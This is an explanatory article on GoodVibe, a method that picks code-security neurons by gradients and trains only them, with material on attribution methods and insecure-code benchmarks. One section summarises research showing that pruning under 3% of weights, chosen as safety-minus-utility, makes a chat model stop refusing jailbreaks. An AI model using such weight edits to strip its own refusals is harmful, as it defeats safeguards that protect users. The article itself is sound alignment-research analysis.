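# Finding security neurons with gradients and training only those neurons

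## Background on insecure code, neurons, gradients and fine-tuning

Language models learn to write code from existing programs, many of which have security flaws. So when a user asks for code without mentioning security, the model often returns code that works but that an attacker can exploit. Some researchers try to change this by retraining only a tiny part of the model. They search for the neurons (single coordinates in the model's internal calculations) that respond most strongly to a security task, then train only those. The main example is *GoodVibe*, by Thang, Wu and colleagues (2026).

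A few lines of C++ show the kind of flaw at issue. Suppose a user asks for a function that greets a person by name, and gets this:

```cpp
void greet(const char* name) {
    char buffer[10];
    strcpy(buffer, name);
    std::cout << "Hello, " << buffer;
}
```

The code works for "Alice", but `strcpy` copies characters until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of a string, without checking how much room the destination has. The ten bytes of `buffer` can hold nine characters and the zero byte. A longer name runs past the end of `buffer` and overwrites whatever is next to it in memory, which is called a buffer overflow. Often the program just crashes, but an attacker who can choose the name can sometimes use the overwritten bytes to take over the program. The fix is easy (checking the length first, or using `std::string`, which allocates the space it needs), but the user didn't ask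 for it, and a quick test with short names wouldn't show that it was missing.

Thang and colleagues also use `strcpy` and a ten-byte buffer as their illustration. They present their prompt as a request from someone who isn't thinking about security, yet it includes instructions to call `strcpy` and to supply a string "that will cause a buffer overflow". Their trained model adds a size check anyway, which makes the code safer but departs slightly from the instructions.

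### How often models write insecure code

The longest-running figures come from Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code. Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (July 2026) covers 11 new models and 80 tasks. Each task is a single function in Java, JavaScript, C# or Python with part of its body missing and a comment describing what the missing part should do. Every gap can be filled in at least one secure way and one insecure way, and the prompt contains no hint about security. Veracode checks the completed code with its own static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Nearly all of the code compiled, and on average the models wrote secure code 56% of the time, compared with 55% in the company's first report a year earlier.

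Results varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of flaw. Models avoided weak cryptography 87% of the time and SQL injection, where a user's text becomes part of a database command, 83% of the time. They avoided cross-site scripting, where one user's text runs as a program in another user's browser, 15% of the time, and log injection, where a user's text can forge entries in a log file, 12% of the time. Veracode attributes this to the fact that a model can avoid SQL injection by learning one safe pattern and always using it, whereas avoiding log injection requires working out where a piece of data came from and where it will end up.

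By late October the average had risen to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing the top score of 73% (Veracode, 2026). The company called this a record, up from 68%, but according to its own July report, GPT-5 Mini scored 72% the year before, so the best score has hardly moved. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, adds that the October average covers 18 models and July's only 11, so part of the rise may come from stronger models being added.

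Vonk also noticed that October's scores for the four kinds of flaw average only about 50%, well below the headline score. The July report has the same gap (49% against 56%), even though its 80 tasks are divided equally among the four flaws. The scores by flaw probably also include older models from earlier rounds. If so, they would change slowly even if the newest models had improved quite a lot, and their flatness would be weak evidence of a lack of progress.

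A July 2026 study found worse results. Ilya Kabanov, of the research organisation The Weather Report, tested two of Google's Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 coding tasks from two existing benchmarks. CyberSecEval uses short snippets, while SusVibes puts the model inside real open-source projects that once had a known vulnerability. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that the models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, but only 24% to 36% of answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to expose.

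Checkmarx, which like Veracode sells code-security products, paid for the study and says that *The Weather Report* kept full control of the design and conclusions. The report's summary page gives 24% to 36% as a share of the working code only, which would make the share of all answers a few points lower. Either way, most of the working code had the flaw.

Kabanov found that the models could often name the right defence when asked. In several cases, a model wrote the exact defence into its planning notes but still produced the vulnerable version. Telling the models to follow security best practice helped by only 1 to 8 percentage points on the repository tasks. Making them write a threat model (a description of who might attack the program and how) before coding and review the code afterwards raised the share of secure and working answers to between 47% and 56%, but took four to five times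 as much computation.

So the model already has at least some of the relevant information, but that information doesn't reliably affect the code it writes. Thang and colleagues start from the same diagnosis and hope that a small adjustment inside the model can fix the problem without extra computation each time someone asks for code. That hope is reasonable, but we can't tell from the diagnosis how small the adjustment can be or where in the model to make it.

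### Neurons, activations and gradients

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both do most of their work by multiplying the vector by a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts:

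$$y = Wx, \qquad y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j$$

Here $x$ is the input vector, $W$ is the weight matrix and $y$ is the output vector. A neuron is one coordinate of the output, $y_i$, and its weights are row $i$ of $W$. Its activation is the value of $y_i$ for a particular token. If the row is $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and $x$ is $(1, 3, 4)$, the activation is $2 - 3 + 2 = 1$.

Papers differ on what they count as a neuron. Many count only the hidden coordinates of the feed-forward part, while GoodVibe counts the rows of weight matrices in both the attention and feed-forward parts. Papers use "security neuron" to mean one that ranked near the top on some score computed from a security task, though it may have little to do with security.

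The score in GoodVibe is computed from gradients of a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output was. For next-token prediction, the loss is usually $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the correct token. The loss is about 0.69 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.11 when $p = 0.9$.

The gradient tells us, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. For a single token, the gradients of all the weights in one neuron's row have a simple form:

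$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}\,x_j$$

The effect of a weight on the loss is the effect of its neuron's activation on the loss, times the input that the weight multiplies. Suppose that raising the activation in the example above by a small amount would raise the loss by 0.2 times that amount. Then the gradients for the row are $0.2 \times (1, 3, 4) = (0.2, 0.6, 0.8)$. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.1, the row becomes $(1.98, -1.06, 0.42)$, the activation for the same input drops from 1 to 0.48, and the loss drops by roughly 0.1. Backpropagation computes the gradients for every weight in one backward pass, which makes it practical to score every neuron in a model with billions of weights.

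A large gradient for a neuron means that a tiny change to it, starting from the current weights, would have a comparatively big effect on this loss for these examples. This doesn't establish that the neuron "does" the task, or show what would happen if someone removed it. The neuron may also matter for other tasks, since it could have equally large gradients on a history quiz.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

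Fine-tuning means continuing to train an already trained model on new examples. To make a model write safer code, researchers typically give it prompts paired with secure solutions and train it to reproduce the solutions. In full fine-tuning every weight may change, and the six models in GoodVibe's experiments have between 4.3 and 14.8 billion weights each.

Fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities through new training. This happens because the same weights support many abilities. A loss computed on secure C++ doesn't measure arithmetic or French, so training will make the model worse at either if that lowers the C++ loss. Forgetting is a severe form of interference, which is any unwanted change in other abilities.

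LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the most common cheaper alternative. It freezes the original matrix $W$ and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W$ holds about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so together they hold only about 65,000. The correction still generally changes every row of $W$, so every neuron in the layer shifts a little. For this reason, Thang and colleagues think LoRA works at too coarse a scale and gives little idea of where in the model the security behaviour sits.

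A restricted update instead changes only the rows of the chosen neurons. This may protect the model's other abilities, but later layers use the outputs of those neurons for every kind of text, so a small change in the weights can still alter answers that have nothing to do with code. Researchers have to measure how much those answers change.

### Code security and refusal safety

People use "safe" for two different properties of a model that writes code. One is code security, which concerns the code the model writes for ordinary requests. For example, a shop owner asks for a page that looks up orders by customer name, and the model pastes the name into a database command. Anyone who types the right characters into the search box can then read every order. The request was harmless, and the model should have written the page with a safe query.

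Refusal safety is about how a model responds to harmful requests. For example, someone might ask for a program that encrypts a stranger's files and demands payment to unlock them, perhaps disguising the request as an exercise for a security course. The model should decline, since well-written code with no overflows would make the program more harmful.

A model might refuse every request for malware and still leave a security flaw in the shop owner's page. Other researchers select neurons in a similar way to strengthen refusals, but success at either strengthening refusals or making code more secure is not evidence that the method works for the other.

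### GoodVibe and its two claims

GoodVibe deals only with code security. Maximilian Thang, Lichao Wu and five colleagues, most of them at the Technical University of Darmstadt, released the paper in February 2026 and revised it in May. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026), which addresses the same problem, lists it under the 35th USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer-security conference. The goal is a model that writes secure code without being asked to. The method scores neurons by the size of their gradients when the model judges whether code is secure, then trains the highest-scoring ones on secure examples. The paper reports up to 2.5 times as much secure code as before.

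Thang and colleagues assume an ordinary user doing "vibe coding", a quick and informal way of programming in which people describe what they want and accept much of the model's code with little review. In their threat model, users send normal prompts and mean no harm, and nobody tampers with the weights once the model is in use. They explicitly leave out adversarial prompts, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training) and deliberate requests for malicious code. They also leave out Python-specific problems and flaws that are visible only across several files.

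These limits make it hard to connect GoodVibe to the figures from Veracode and Kabanov. GoodVibe's tests cover C++, Java, Swift and Go, of which Veracode tested only Java. Kabanov used repository tasks, a kind of problem that GoodVibe excludes. Thang and colleagues trained six fairly small open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google, released between 2023 and 2025, while Kabanov tested leading commercial models of 2026. The 2026 figures show that insecure code from models is still common, but a good result on GoodVibe's tests wouldn't tell us how much the method would change those figures.

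The method rests on the claims that a model's security behaviour depends mainly on a small number of neurons, and that training only those neurons preserves the model's other abilities. Either claim could be true without the other. A few neurons might control security behaviour but also be important for arithmetic or grammar, in which case training them would damage those abilities. If security behaviour is instead spread across the whole network, training a few neurons might still do little harm to other abilities, simply because so little of the model changes. Neurons picked at random might then work nearly as well as those found with gradients.

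## How a gradient scores a neuron for security

To score neurons, Thang and colleagues ask the model whether labelled snippets of code are secure. The snippets come from a public dataset by CyberNative, which holds 4,656 pairs of secure and insecure code. Both halves of a pair answer the same request. The prompt ends where the next token should be "0" or "1". At that point the model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token. Thang and colleagues keep only the logits for "0" and "1", written $z_0$ and $z_1$ here, and turn them into a probability:

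$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_0)}}$$

The loss is again the cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the right answer. Suppose "1" means insecure, the snippet is insecure, and the logits are $z_0 = 1$ and $z_1 = 2$. Then $p_1$ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

One backward pass gives the gradient of this loss with respect to the output of every linear layer, at every token of the prompt. If the prompt has $T$ tokens, neuron $i$ has $T$ gradients, $G_{1,i}$ to $G_{T,i}$. Its score for the snippet is their average size, ignoring sign:

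$$g_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |G_{t,i}|$$

Thang and colleagues average these scores over all the snippets and keep the top 50 neurons in each layer.

The paper's parameter counts show that "layer" means a single weight matrix rather than a whole transformer block. CodeLlama-7B has 32 blocks with seven weight matrices each, four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part. Fifty rows from each matrix come to 56.9 million weights, close to the 57.1 million the paper gives before a later step that shrinks the number. So the method picks 350 neurons per block, or 11,200 in total.

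The missing 0.2 million is almost exactly 50 rows of the model's final layer, which produces the logits. The counts for the two Qwen3 models also fit better with those rows included. Each row of the final layer belongs to one token in the vocabulary. Since the loss uses only the logits for "0" and "1", every other token's row has a gradient of exactly zero, and at least 48 of the 50 places would have gone to rows with a score of zero. These rows are too few to matter much, but the method fills 50 places in every layer whether or not anything there is relevant. Thang and colleagues use a quota because gradients differ in scale between layers, and a single ranking might draw nearly all its neurons from a few layers. They also expect early layers to deal with tasks such as memory handling and later ones with higher-level logic. Finding security neurons in every layer can't test that expectation,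 because the quota guarantees it.

### What the labels contribute

The labels play a smaller part in the score than one might expect. Write $c$ for the correct label (0 or 1) and $y_{t,i}$ for the neuron's activation at token $t$. The gradient then splits into two factors:

$$|G_{t,i}| = |p_1 - c| \times \left|\frac{\partial (z_1 - z_0)}{\partial y_{t,i}}\right|$$

Only the factor $|p_1 - c|$ depends on the label, and it is the same for every neuron. It is 0.27 in the example above and would have been 0.73 if the snippet had been secure. The label therefore affects how much a snippet counts in the average, with the model's mistakes counting most, but not which neurons score highest on that snippet. If the model were completely unsure about every snippet ($p_1 = 0.5$), shuffling all the labels would leave the ranking unchanged.

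The score picks out neurons that can switch the model's answer between "0" and "1" when it reads code. Some of them may help recognise an unchecked buffer, while others might affect the answer to any "0" or "1" question. One way to separate them would be to ask an unrelated question about the same snippets, such as whether the program reads a file, and see how much the list of neurons changes.

### Two formulas that can disagree

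The paper defines the security score twice. Its Equation 1 uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the neuron's weights. Its Equation 8, which describes the calculation in the implementation, is the average above and uses the gradient with respect to the neuron's output. The chain rule connects them. A neuron uses the same row of weights at every token, so the gradient for the row adds up over tokens:

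$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = \sum_{t} G_{t,i}\, x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$. Because the terms in this sum keep their signs, they can cancel. Equation 8 removes the signs before averaging, so nothing cancels. Take two tokens with the same input $x$, and two neurons:

| Neuron | Output gradient, token 1 | Output gradient, token 2 | Score by Equation 8 | Gradient of the weights |
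|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6x |

Equation 8 ranks A above B, but Equation 1 reverses the order. The difference matters because GoodVibe trains the weights in its next stage. On this example, a training step on the same loss would not change A's weights, since any change that helped at one token would hurt equally at the other.

With a single token, the two formulas always rank the neurons in a layer the same way, because those neurons all receive the same input. The rankings also agree for each snippet in most of the last block, where only the final token can still affect the answer. In earlier blocks, the answer depends on many tokens, so the rankings can differ. Computing both would show how often they differ in practice.

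There is a reasonable case for removing the signs early, because signed contributions can cancel when they are added. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) scored neurons in image-recognition networks to remove the least useful ones. Sums of signed contributions over a large group of weights had very low correlation with the true effect of removing the group, because gradients in a fully trained network average out to nearly zero. Squaring each contribution before adding worked better. But those sums were over weights rather than tokens, and a language model hasn't been trained to convergence on CyberNative's labels, so cancellation may be less of a problem for GoodVibe.

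### From sensitivity to the effect of removal

How much a neuron contributes at present depends on its activation as well as its gradient. If $a$ is the activation, the usual estimate of what happens when we set it to zero is

$$L(0) \approx L(a) - a\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) multiplies a neuron's gradient by its activation and uses the absolute value as the neuron's score. A neuron with a gradient of 0.5 and an activation of 0.01 scores 0.005, while one with a gradient of 0.05 and an activation of 4 scores 0.2. Ranking by gradient alone would reverse their order.

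The plain gradient may be a reasonable choice for GoodVibe. Thang and colleagues want neurons to train, and a neuron that is nearly inactive now could become useful if training made it more active. But the plain gradient doesn't measure whether a neuron responds to insecure code. Suppose two neurons both push the answer towards "1", each adding 0.8 to $z_1 - z_0$ for every unit of activation. One has an activation of 2 on insecure snippets and 0 on secure ones. The other always has an activation of 1. If the model is unsure about every snippet, so that $|p_1 - c|$ is 0.5, both neurons get a score of 0.4, although the constant one doesn't help the model tell secure code from insecure code.

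*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by multiplying the gradient by the difference in activation between two contrasting inputs. Applied to $z_1 - z_0$, this score would be 1.6 for the first neuron and zero for the constant one. GoodVibe's data would suit the score well, since every secure snippet has an insecure partner. The snippets in a pair differ in length, so comparing activations token by token would be awkward, but comparing them at the final token would be easy.

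### Integrated gradients

Gradient times activation has its own weakness, which is that the gradient can be misleading about large changes. Suppose the probability of a correct answer depends on one activation like this:

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(10a - 5)}}$$

At $a = 1$ the probability is 0.993. Setting $a$ to zero lowers it to 0.007, so the probability depends almost entirely on this neuron. But the curve is almost flat at $a = 1$, with a slope of about 0.07, so gradient times activation predicts a drop of only 0.07.

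Integrated gradients deal with this by measuring the slope all the way along. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used the technique to look for neurons that express facts in BERT, an early language model. They raised each activation from zero to its actual value $\bar{a}$ and added up the gradients:

$$\text{Attr} = \bar{a}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{a})}{\partial a}\,d\alpha$$

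In practice, they approximated the integral with 20 steps. In the example above, this gives 0.99, very close to the true drop.

For a single neuron scaled on its own, the integral is $P(\bar{a}) - P(0)$. A single run with the neuron switched off would give the same number, so integrated gradients save work only if each pass covers many neurons. Dai and colleagues needed an average of 13.3 seconds per fact, with nine prompts and 36,864 neurons. That is far too fast to have run a separate 20-step path for each neuron, so they presumably scaled many activations together. If so, the scores divide the neurons' combined effect among them, and a neuron's score may differ from the effect of removing it alone.

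Dai and colleagues then kept only neurons that scored highly on most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact, which left about four per fact. Setting those to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for neurons chosen by activation. This is decent evidence that the high-scoring neurons are relevant to the facts. However, filling in a missing word is a much simpler task than writing secure code.

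### How far to trust a single gradient

Several recent papers have compared gradient estimates with real interventions. Most study attribution patching, which estimates what would happen if a component's activation on one prompt were replaced by its activation on another. The estimate is the gradient times the change in activation, $\delta$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

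$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf{T}} H \delta + \text{a smaller remainder}$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the gradient itself changes. They found that most of the error comes from the layers after the component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, with almost no correlation between the two. When they used the neuron's own curvature to correct the estimate, the error rose above 750%, which was worse than no correction.

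Their reliability score is the size of the first error term divided by the size of the estimate, so a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. For the curve above, the score is about 4.9, which would flag that neuron. Adding the second-order term raises the predicted drop from 0.07 to 0.39, still well below the actual drop of 0.99. Zhang and Wang therefore also offer a version that splits a large change into several steps, much as integrated gradients do.

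How much this matters varies by model and task. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.946 between gradient estimates and real interventions in one robot-control model, GR00T N1.7. In another, π0.5, the estimates had the wrong sign for one kind of change to the instructions. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error on GPT-2. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares integrated gradients with the one-point product of gradient and activation by testing how well the top-ranked attention heads and feed-forward layers reproduce a model's behaviour. The two methods did about equally well on grammar tasks, but on four arithmetic tasks integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20, while the one-point product scored 0.14 on each.

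GoodVibe's score doesn't include an activation or a change in activation, so it doesn't predict the effect of any particular intervention that these methods could check. Thang and colleagues describe gradients as a way to find neurons that "causally influence" security predictions, which is true for very small changes. Training proceeds in small steps, so a local measure makes more sense for choosing what to train than for explaining what a neuron does, but the steps add up over two passes through the data. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) is more cautious. It uses gradient scores only to produce a broad list of candidate neurons, then selects from that list using direct interventions.

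### Scoring neurons on open-ended answers

In refusal safety, a model's reply to a harmful request has no single correct wording, so Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks*, use the model's own answer as the reference. Their method, Targeted Neuron Tuning, counts only the feed-forward hidden units as neurons and identifies each with a column of the matrix that takes those units as input.

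They give the model a jailbreak prompt, let it answer by always choosing the most probable token, and record its probabilities at each step. Next they scale one neuron's activation $v$ by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and recompute the probabilities, while feeding in the tokens of the original answer so that the two versions stay aligned. Similarity to the original answer is the negative of the average cross-entropy over its $T$ tokens:

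$$\text{Sim}(\alpha v) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{CE}\left(Y(\alpha v)^{(t)},\, Y_{\text{natural}}^{(t)}\right)$$

The neuron's score is then

$$I = v\int_0^1 -\frac{\partial\, \text{Sim}(\alpha v)}{\partial v}\,d\alpha$$

which they approximate with ten steps.

The score needs gradients taken along the path from zero to the activation's actual value. If we treat the original answer as the cross-entropy target, similarity peaks at the actual value, because the model's output then matches the original exactly. The slope at a peak is zero, so a single gradient taken there would give every neuron a score of zero.

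The integral captures a neuron's effect on similarity even though the gradient at the starting point is zero. Suppose the model originally gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and switching a neuron off changes them to 0.6 and 0.4. The cross-entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.55, so similarity falls by 0.23. With the signs as printed, the integral gives $\text{Sim}(0) - \text{Sim}(v)$, which is −0.23. But Shi and colleagues describe influential neurons as having higher scores, so they presumably rank by the opposite sign.

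The method first selects the highest-scoring neurons for each prompt, taking the top 100 in the two smaller models tested and the top 200 in the two larger ones. It then keeps the neurons that make this list for more than 5% of the prompts for a given attack. If the scoring used the same 100 prompts per attack as the training, a neuron would need to make the list for only six of them. Dai and colleagues started with a threshold of 70%, but their prompts were different wordings of a single fact, which should have much more in common than 100 different harmful requests.

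The score does not depend on whether the answer was safe. Gemma-2B-it, one of the four models, responded safely to 74% of test prompts from an attack called DeepInception before any training. If the scoring prompts were similar, most of its reference answers were safe and some were harmful, and the score treats both alike. A neuron that keeps sentences grammatical could also score highly on every prompt. Shi and colleagues suggest that, for attacks written in Chinese, their method finds neurons for handling the language as well as neurons for recognising harmful intent.

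### Subtracting what matters for everything else

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem earlier, again for refusal safety, in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They also scored the model on ordinary tasks and removed from the list anything important for both those tasks and safety.

They used a score called SNIP, which other researchers had developed for cutting weights out of networks before training. It applies to single weights, which Wei and colleagues call neurons:

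$$I(W_{ij}) = \text{average over examples of } \left|W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. The neuron from the background section had weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and gradients $(0.2, 0.6, 0.8)$, so its SNIP scores are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. Removing the second weight would have the largest estimated effect, even though the third has the largest gradient. If we add the products of weight and gradient with their signs, we get $0.4 - 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.2$, which equals the neuron's gradient times its activation. So three weights that look important individually may have a small combined effect.

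*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses a version that keeps the sign, so the scores also predict whether removing a weight would raise or lower the loss. Adding the scores of several weights roughly predicts the effect of removing them all, but the sum misses interactions between weights, which can matter when many change at once.

For the safety score, Wei and colleagues used 420 harmful instructions with refusals written by Llama2-7B-chat. For the utility score, they used ordinary instructions and answers, after filtering out anything related to safety. In each row of each weight matrix, they took the top $q$% of weights by safety score and the top $p$% by utility score, and kept the set difference:

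$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{safety}}(q) - S^{\text{utility}}(p)$$

If a row has 1,000 weights and both percentages are 5, each list contains 50 weights. If 30 appear on both lists, the other 20 on the safety list remain.

When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. When they instead removed only the weights in the set difference, less than 3% of the total, nearly all their attacks succeeded and accuracy stayed above 0.5. Evidently, the model needed many of the top safety weights for almost everything.

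The set difference depends on which ordinary tasks the utility dataset includes. A weight that matters only for translating Welsh, for example, could stay on the safety list if the dataset had no Welsh translation examples. The check is still useful, and GoodVibe lacks one like it because it scores neurons on the security task alone and doesn't filter out general-purpose ones.

### Neurons in the residual stream

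Some of GoodVibe's neurons are particularly likely to be general-purpose. In the Llama and Qwen models, each block's attention part adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and then its feed-forward part does the same. This vector carries information from each block to the next. The last matrix in each part has one row for every coordinate of the vector, so when GoodVibe picks 50 rows from each of those two matrices, it is picking coordinates that all the later blocks share.

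These rows make up 100 of the 350 neurons selected in each block. In CodeLlama-7B they contain about 42% of the selected weights because rows of the last feed-forward matrix are unusually long. By contrast, each of Shi and colleagues' hidden units belongs to a single feed-forward layer, and its activation affects the residual stream only through its own column of weights.

The gradient for a residual-stream row is also hard to interpret. Addition passes gradients back unchanged, so the row gets the gradient of the whole running total at that coordinate, however much of that total this block supplied. A high score means the model's answer is sensitive to the coordinate, but the information there may have come from a different block. Because neighbouring blocks add to the same running vector, the method may select many of the same coordinates in each of them.

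Training such a row could still work, because it changes what the block adds to an influential coordinate, but the row seems unlikely to be a dedicated part of the model's security reasoning.

### Judging code and writing code

The weakest step in the argument is from reviewing code to writing it. GoodVibe scores neurons by their effect on the "0" or "1" the model outputs after reading a finished snippet, but it aims to change which tokens the model generates while the code is still incomplete.

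The models in Kabanov's study could often name a defence that their own code lacked, and a similar gap appears when models review code. *Broken by Default* (2026) took programs that several models had written and a theorem prover had shown to be vulnerable, then asked each model to review its own. The models recognised the problem in 70 of 89 programs. However, the request to look for vulnerabilities was a strong hint, and because all 89 programs were vulnerable, the test couldn't measure how often the models would raise false alarms. The result still fits with *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, which found that current systems broadly know the principles of secure coding before they write anything.

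Thang and colleagues' explanation is that the neurons behind these judgements already encode the right knowledge, and that training can make them more influential when the model writes. This may be right, but a model might also use largely different neurons when answering a question about `strcpy` and when choosing whether to call it in code. The neurons that best predict the review answer could then be poor places to intervene.

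Wei and colleagues found this kind of gap in refusal safety. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama2-7B-chat's attention heads, the parallel units within the attention part. For more than half the heads, the classifier distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers reduced refusals less than removing weights chosen by set difference, for the same loss of general ability. Information about harm was present throughout the model, and its presence in a particular head was a weak guide to what produced the refusals.

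Researchers could also score neurons on writing code directly. For each pair in the CyberNative data, they could compute the log-probabilities of the secure and insecure versions given the original request, and take the gradient of the difference. The scores would reflect the choice between the two programs, including the point where one calls `strcpy` and the other checks the length, but they would also pick up differences in the programs' style or length. Thang and colleagues found that neurons chosen by gradient worked better than neurons chosen by activation or at random, so the review test seems to find something useful. Comparing it with a writing-based score would help establish whether judging code is a good way to find the neurons that matter for writing it.

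## How training is confined to the chosen neurons

GoodVibe's scoring stage produces a list of 50 neurons for each weight matrix. The next stage trains the rows of weights that belong to those neurons and leaves the rest alone. For each matrix, Thang and colleagues write

$$W = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W$$

where $W_{\text{base}}$ holds the original weights, which stay frozen, and $\Delta W$ is the update. Only the selected neurons' rows of $\Delta W$ can differ from zero. In a small matrix with four neurons and three inputs, selecting the second neuron gives

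$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ u_1 & u_2 & u_3 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and training can change only $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$.

The task changes between scoring and training. Scoring uses both the secure and the insecure program in each CyberNative pair, with their labels. Training uses only the secure programs, which the model learns to reproduce token by token in two passes over the data. There are 424 pairs per language. The insecure programs therefore influence which neurons GoodVibe trains, but the training loss has no term that penalizes insecure code.

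Thang and colleagues also freeze the biases, which are constants that some layers add to their outputs. This makes little difference because the Llama and Qwen3 models have no biases in these layers.

Keeping $\Delta W$ separate from $W_{\text{base}}$ prevents the optimiser, AdamW, from changing the frozen rows. AdamW can shrink every weight it updates slightly at each step, even a weight whose gradient is zero. If it were applied to the whole matrix, the frozen rows could still change even with their gradients set to zero. When it updates only $\Delta W$, any shrinking moves the model back towards its original weights. After training, Thang and colleagues add $\Delta W$ to $W_{\text{base}}$ and save the result as an ordinary matrix, so the finished model is no larger or slower than the original.

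### Clusters that share an update

GoodVibe usually sorts the 50 selected neurons in each matrix into clusters and gives all the neurons in a cluster the same update vector. If neurons 3, 17 and 40 form a cluster with the vector $u$, training adds $u$ to each of their three rows in the matrix. The rows still differ afterwards because they started from different weights.

Thang and colleagues describe clustering neurons by features derived from each neuron's gradient importance, although their abstract calls the clustering "activation-driven". They use k-means, which assigns every neuron to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until little changes.

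To check whether the clusters are well separated, they use the silhouette score. For one neuron it is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the neuron's average distance from the others in its cluster and $b$ is its average distance from the neurons in the nearest other cluster. With $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, the score is 0.75. A score near zero means the neuron could just as well belong to the other cluster. If the average score for a matrix falls below 0.05, GoodVibe skips clustering there and trains the neurons independently.

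This is a very low bar. Suppose the only feature is the importance score, so the neurons are points on a line. Points spread evenly along a line form no groups, but if we cut the line in the middle and call the halves clusters, the average silhouette is about 0.63. Thang and colleagues report scores of 0.70 to 0.78 for some of CodeLlama-7B's attention matrices and take them as a sign that the neurons form coherent groups. If their features are close to one-dimensional, those scores are weak evidence of such groups.

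There is also a problem with signs. Because the importance score ignores them, two neurons can have the same importance even if one should become more active and the other less. The gradient for a shared vector is the sum of the gradients for its neurons' rows:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = \sum_{i \in \text{cluster}} \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_i} = \sum_t \Big(\sum_{i \in \text{cluster}} G_{t,i}\Big)\, x_t$$

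If a cluster contains two neurons with output gradients of +0.4 and −0.4 at every token, these gradients cancel and the shared vector doesn't move, although training either neuron alone would have reduced the loss. Clustering on signed gradients would put these neurons in different clusters. The control experiments address whether sharing helps or harms in practice.

### How many numbers training can change

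In CodeLlama-7B, six of the seven matrices in each block take 4,096 inputs, and the last feed-forward matrix takes 11,008. The 56.9 million selected weights counted earlier come from

$$50 \times (6 \times 4{,}096 + 11{,}008) \times 32 = 56{,}934{,}400$$

Thang and colleagues report 57.1 million trainable parameters without clustering and 1.7 million with it. One update vector for every matrix in the blocks would require 56,934,400 ÷ 50, or about 1.14 million parameters, so 1.7 million is an average of roughly 1.5 vectors per matrix. By the same calculation, the other five models average between 1.3 and 1.5.

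This average is oddly low. The silhouette score is defined only for two or more clusters, and two vectors per matrix would already require 2.3 million numbers. Matrices where GoodVibe skipped clustering would raise the total, since each would need 50 vectors. For the total to be only 1.7 million, some matrices must have a single vector for all 50 neurons, or no update at all. But Thang and colleagues introduced the threshold partly to prevent k-means from putting every neuron in one cluster. Their released code should show whether these matrices have a single vector or no update.

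With so few vectors, GoodVibe comes close to LoRA. We can write the clustered update as

$$\Delta W = M U$$

where the rows of $U$ are the shared vectors and $M$ is a table of zeros and ones recording which neuron belongs to which cluster. LoRA's update, $BA$, has the same form. The difference is that LoRA trains both matrices, whereas GoodVibe fixes $M$ in advance and trains only $U$. Most rows of $M$ are zero, which is what keeps the update away from unselected neurons.

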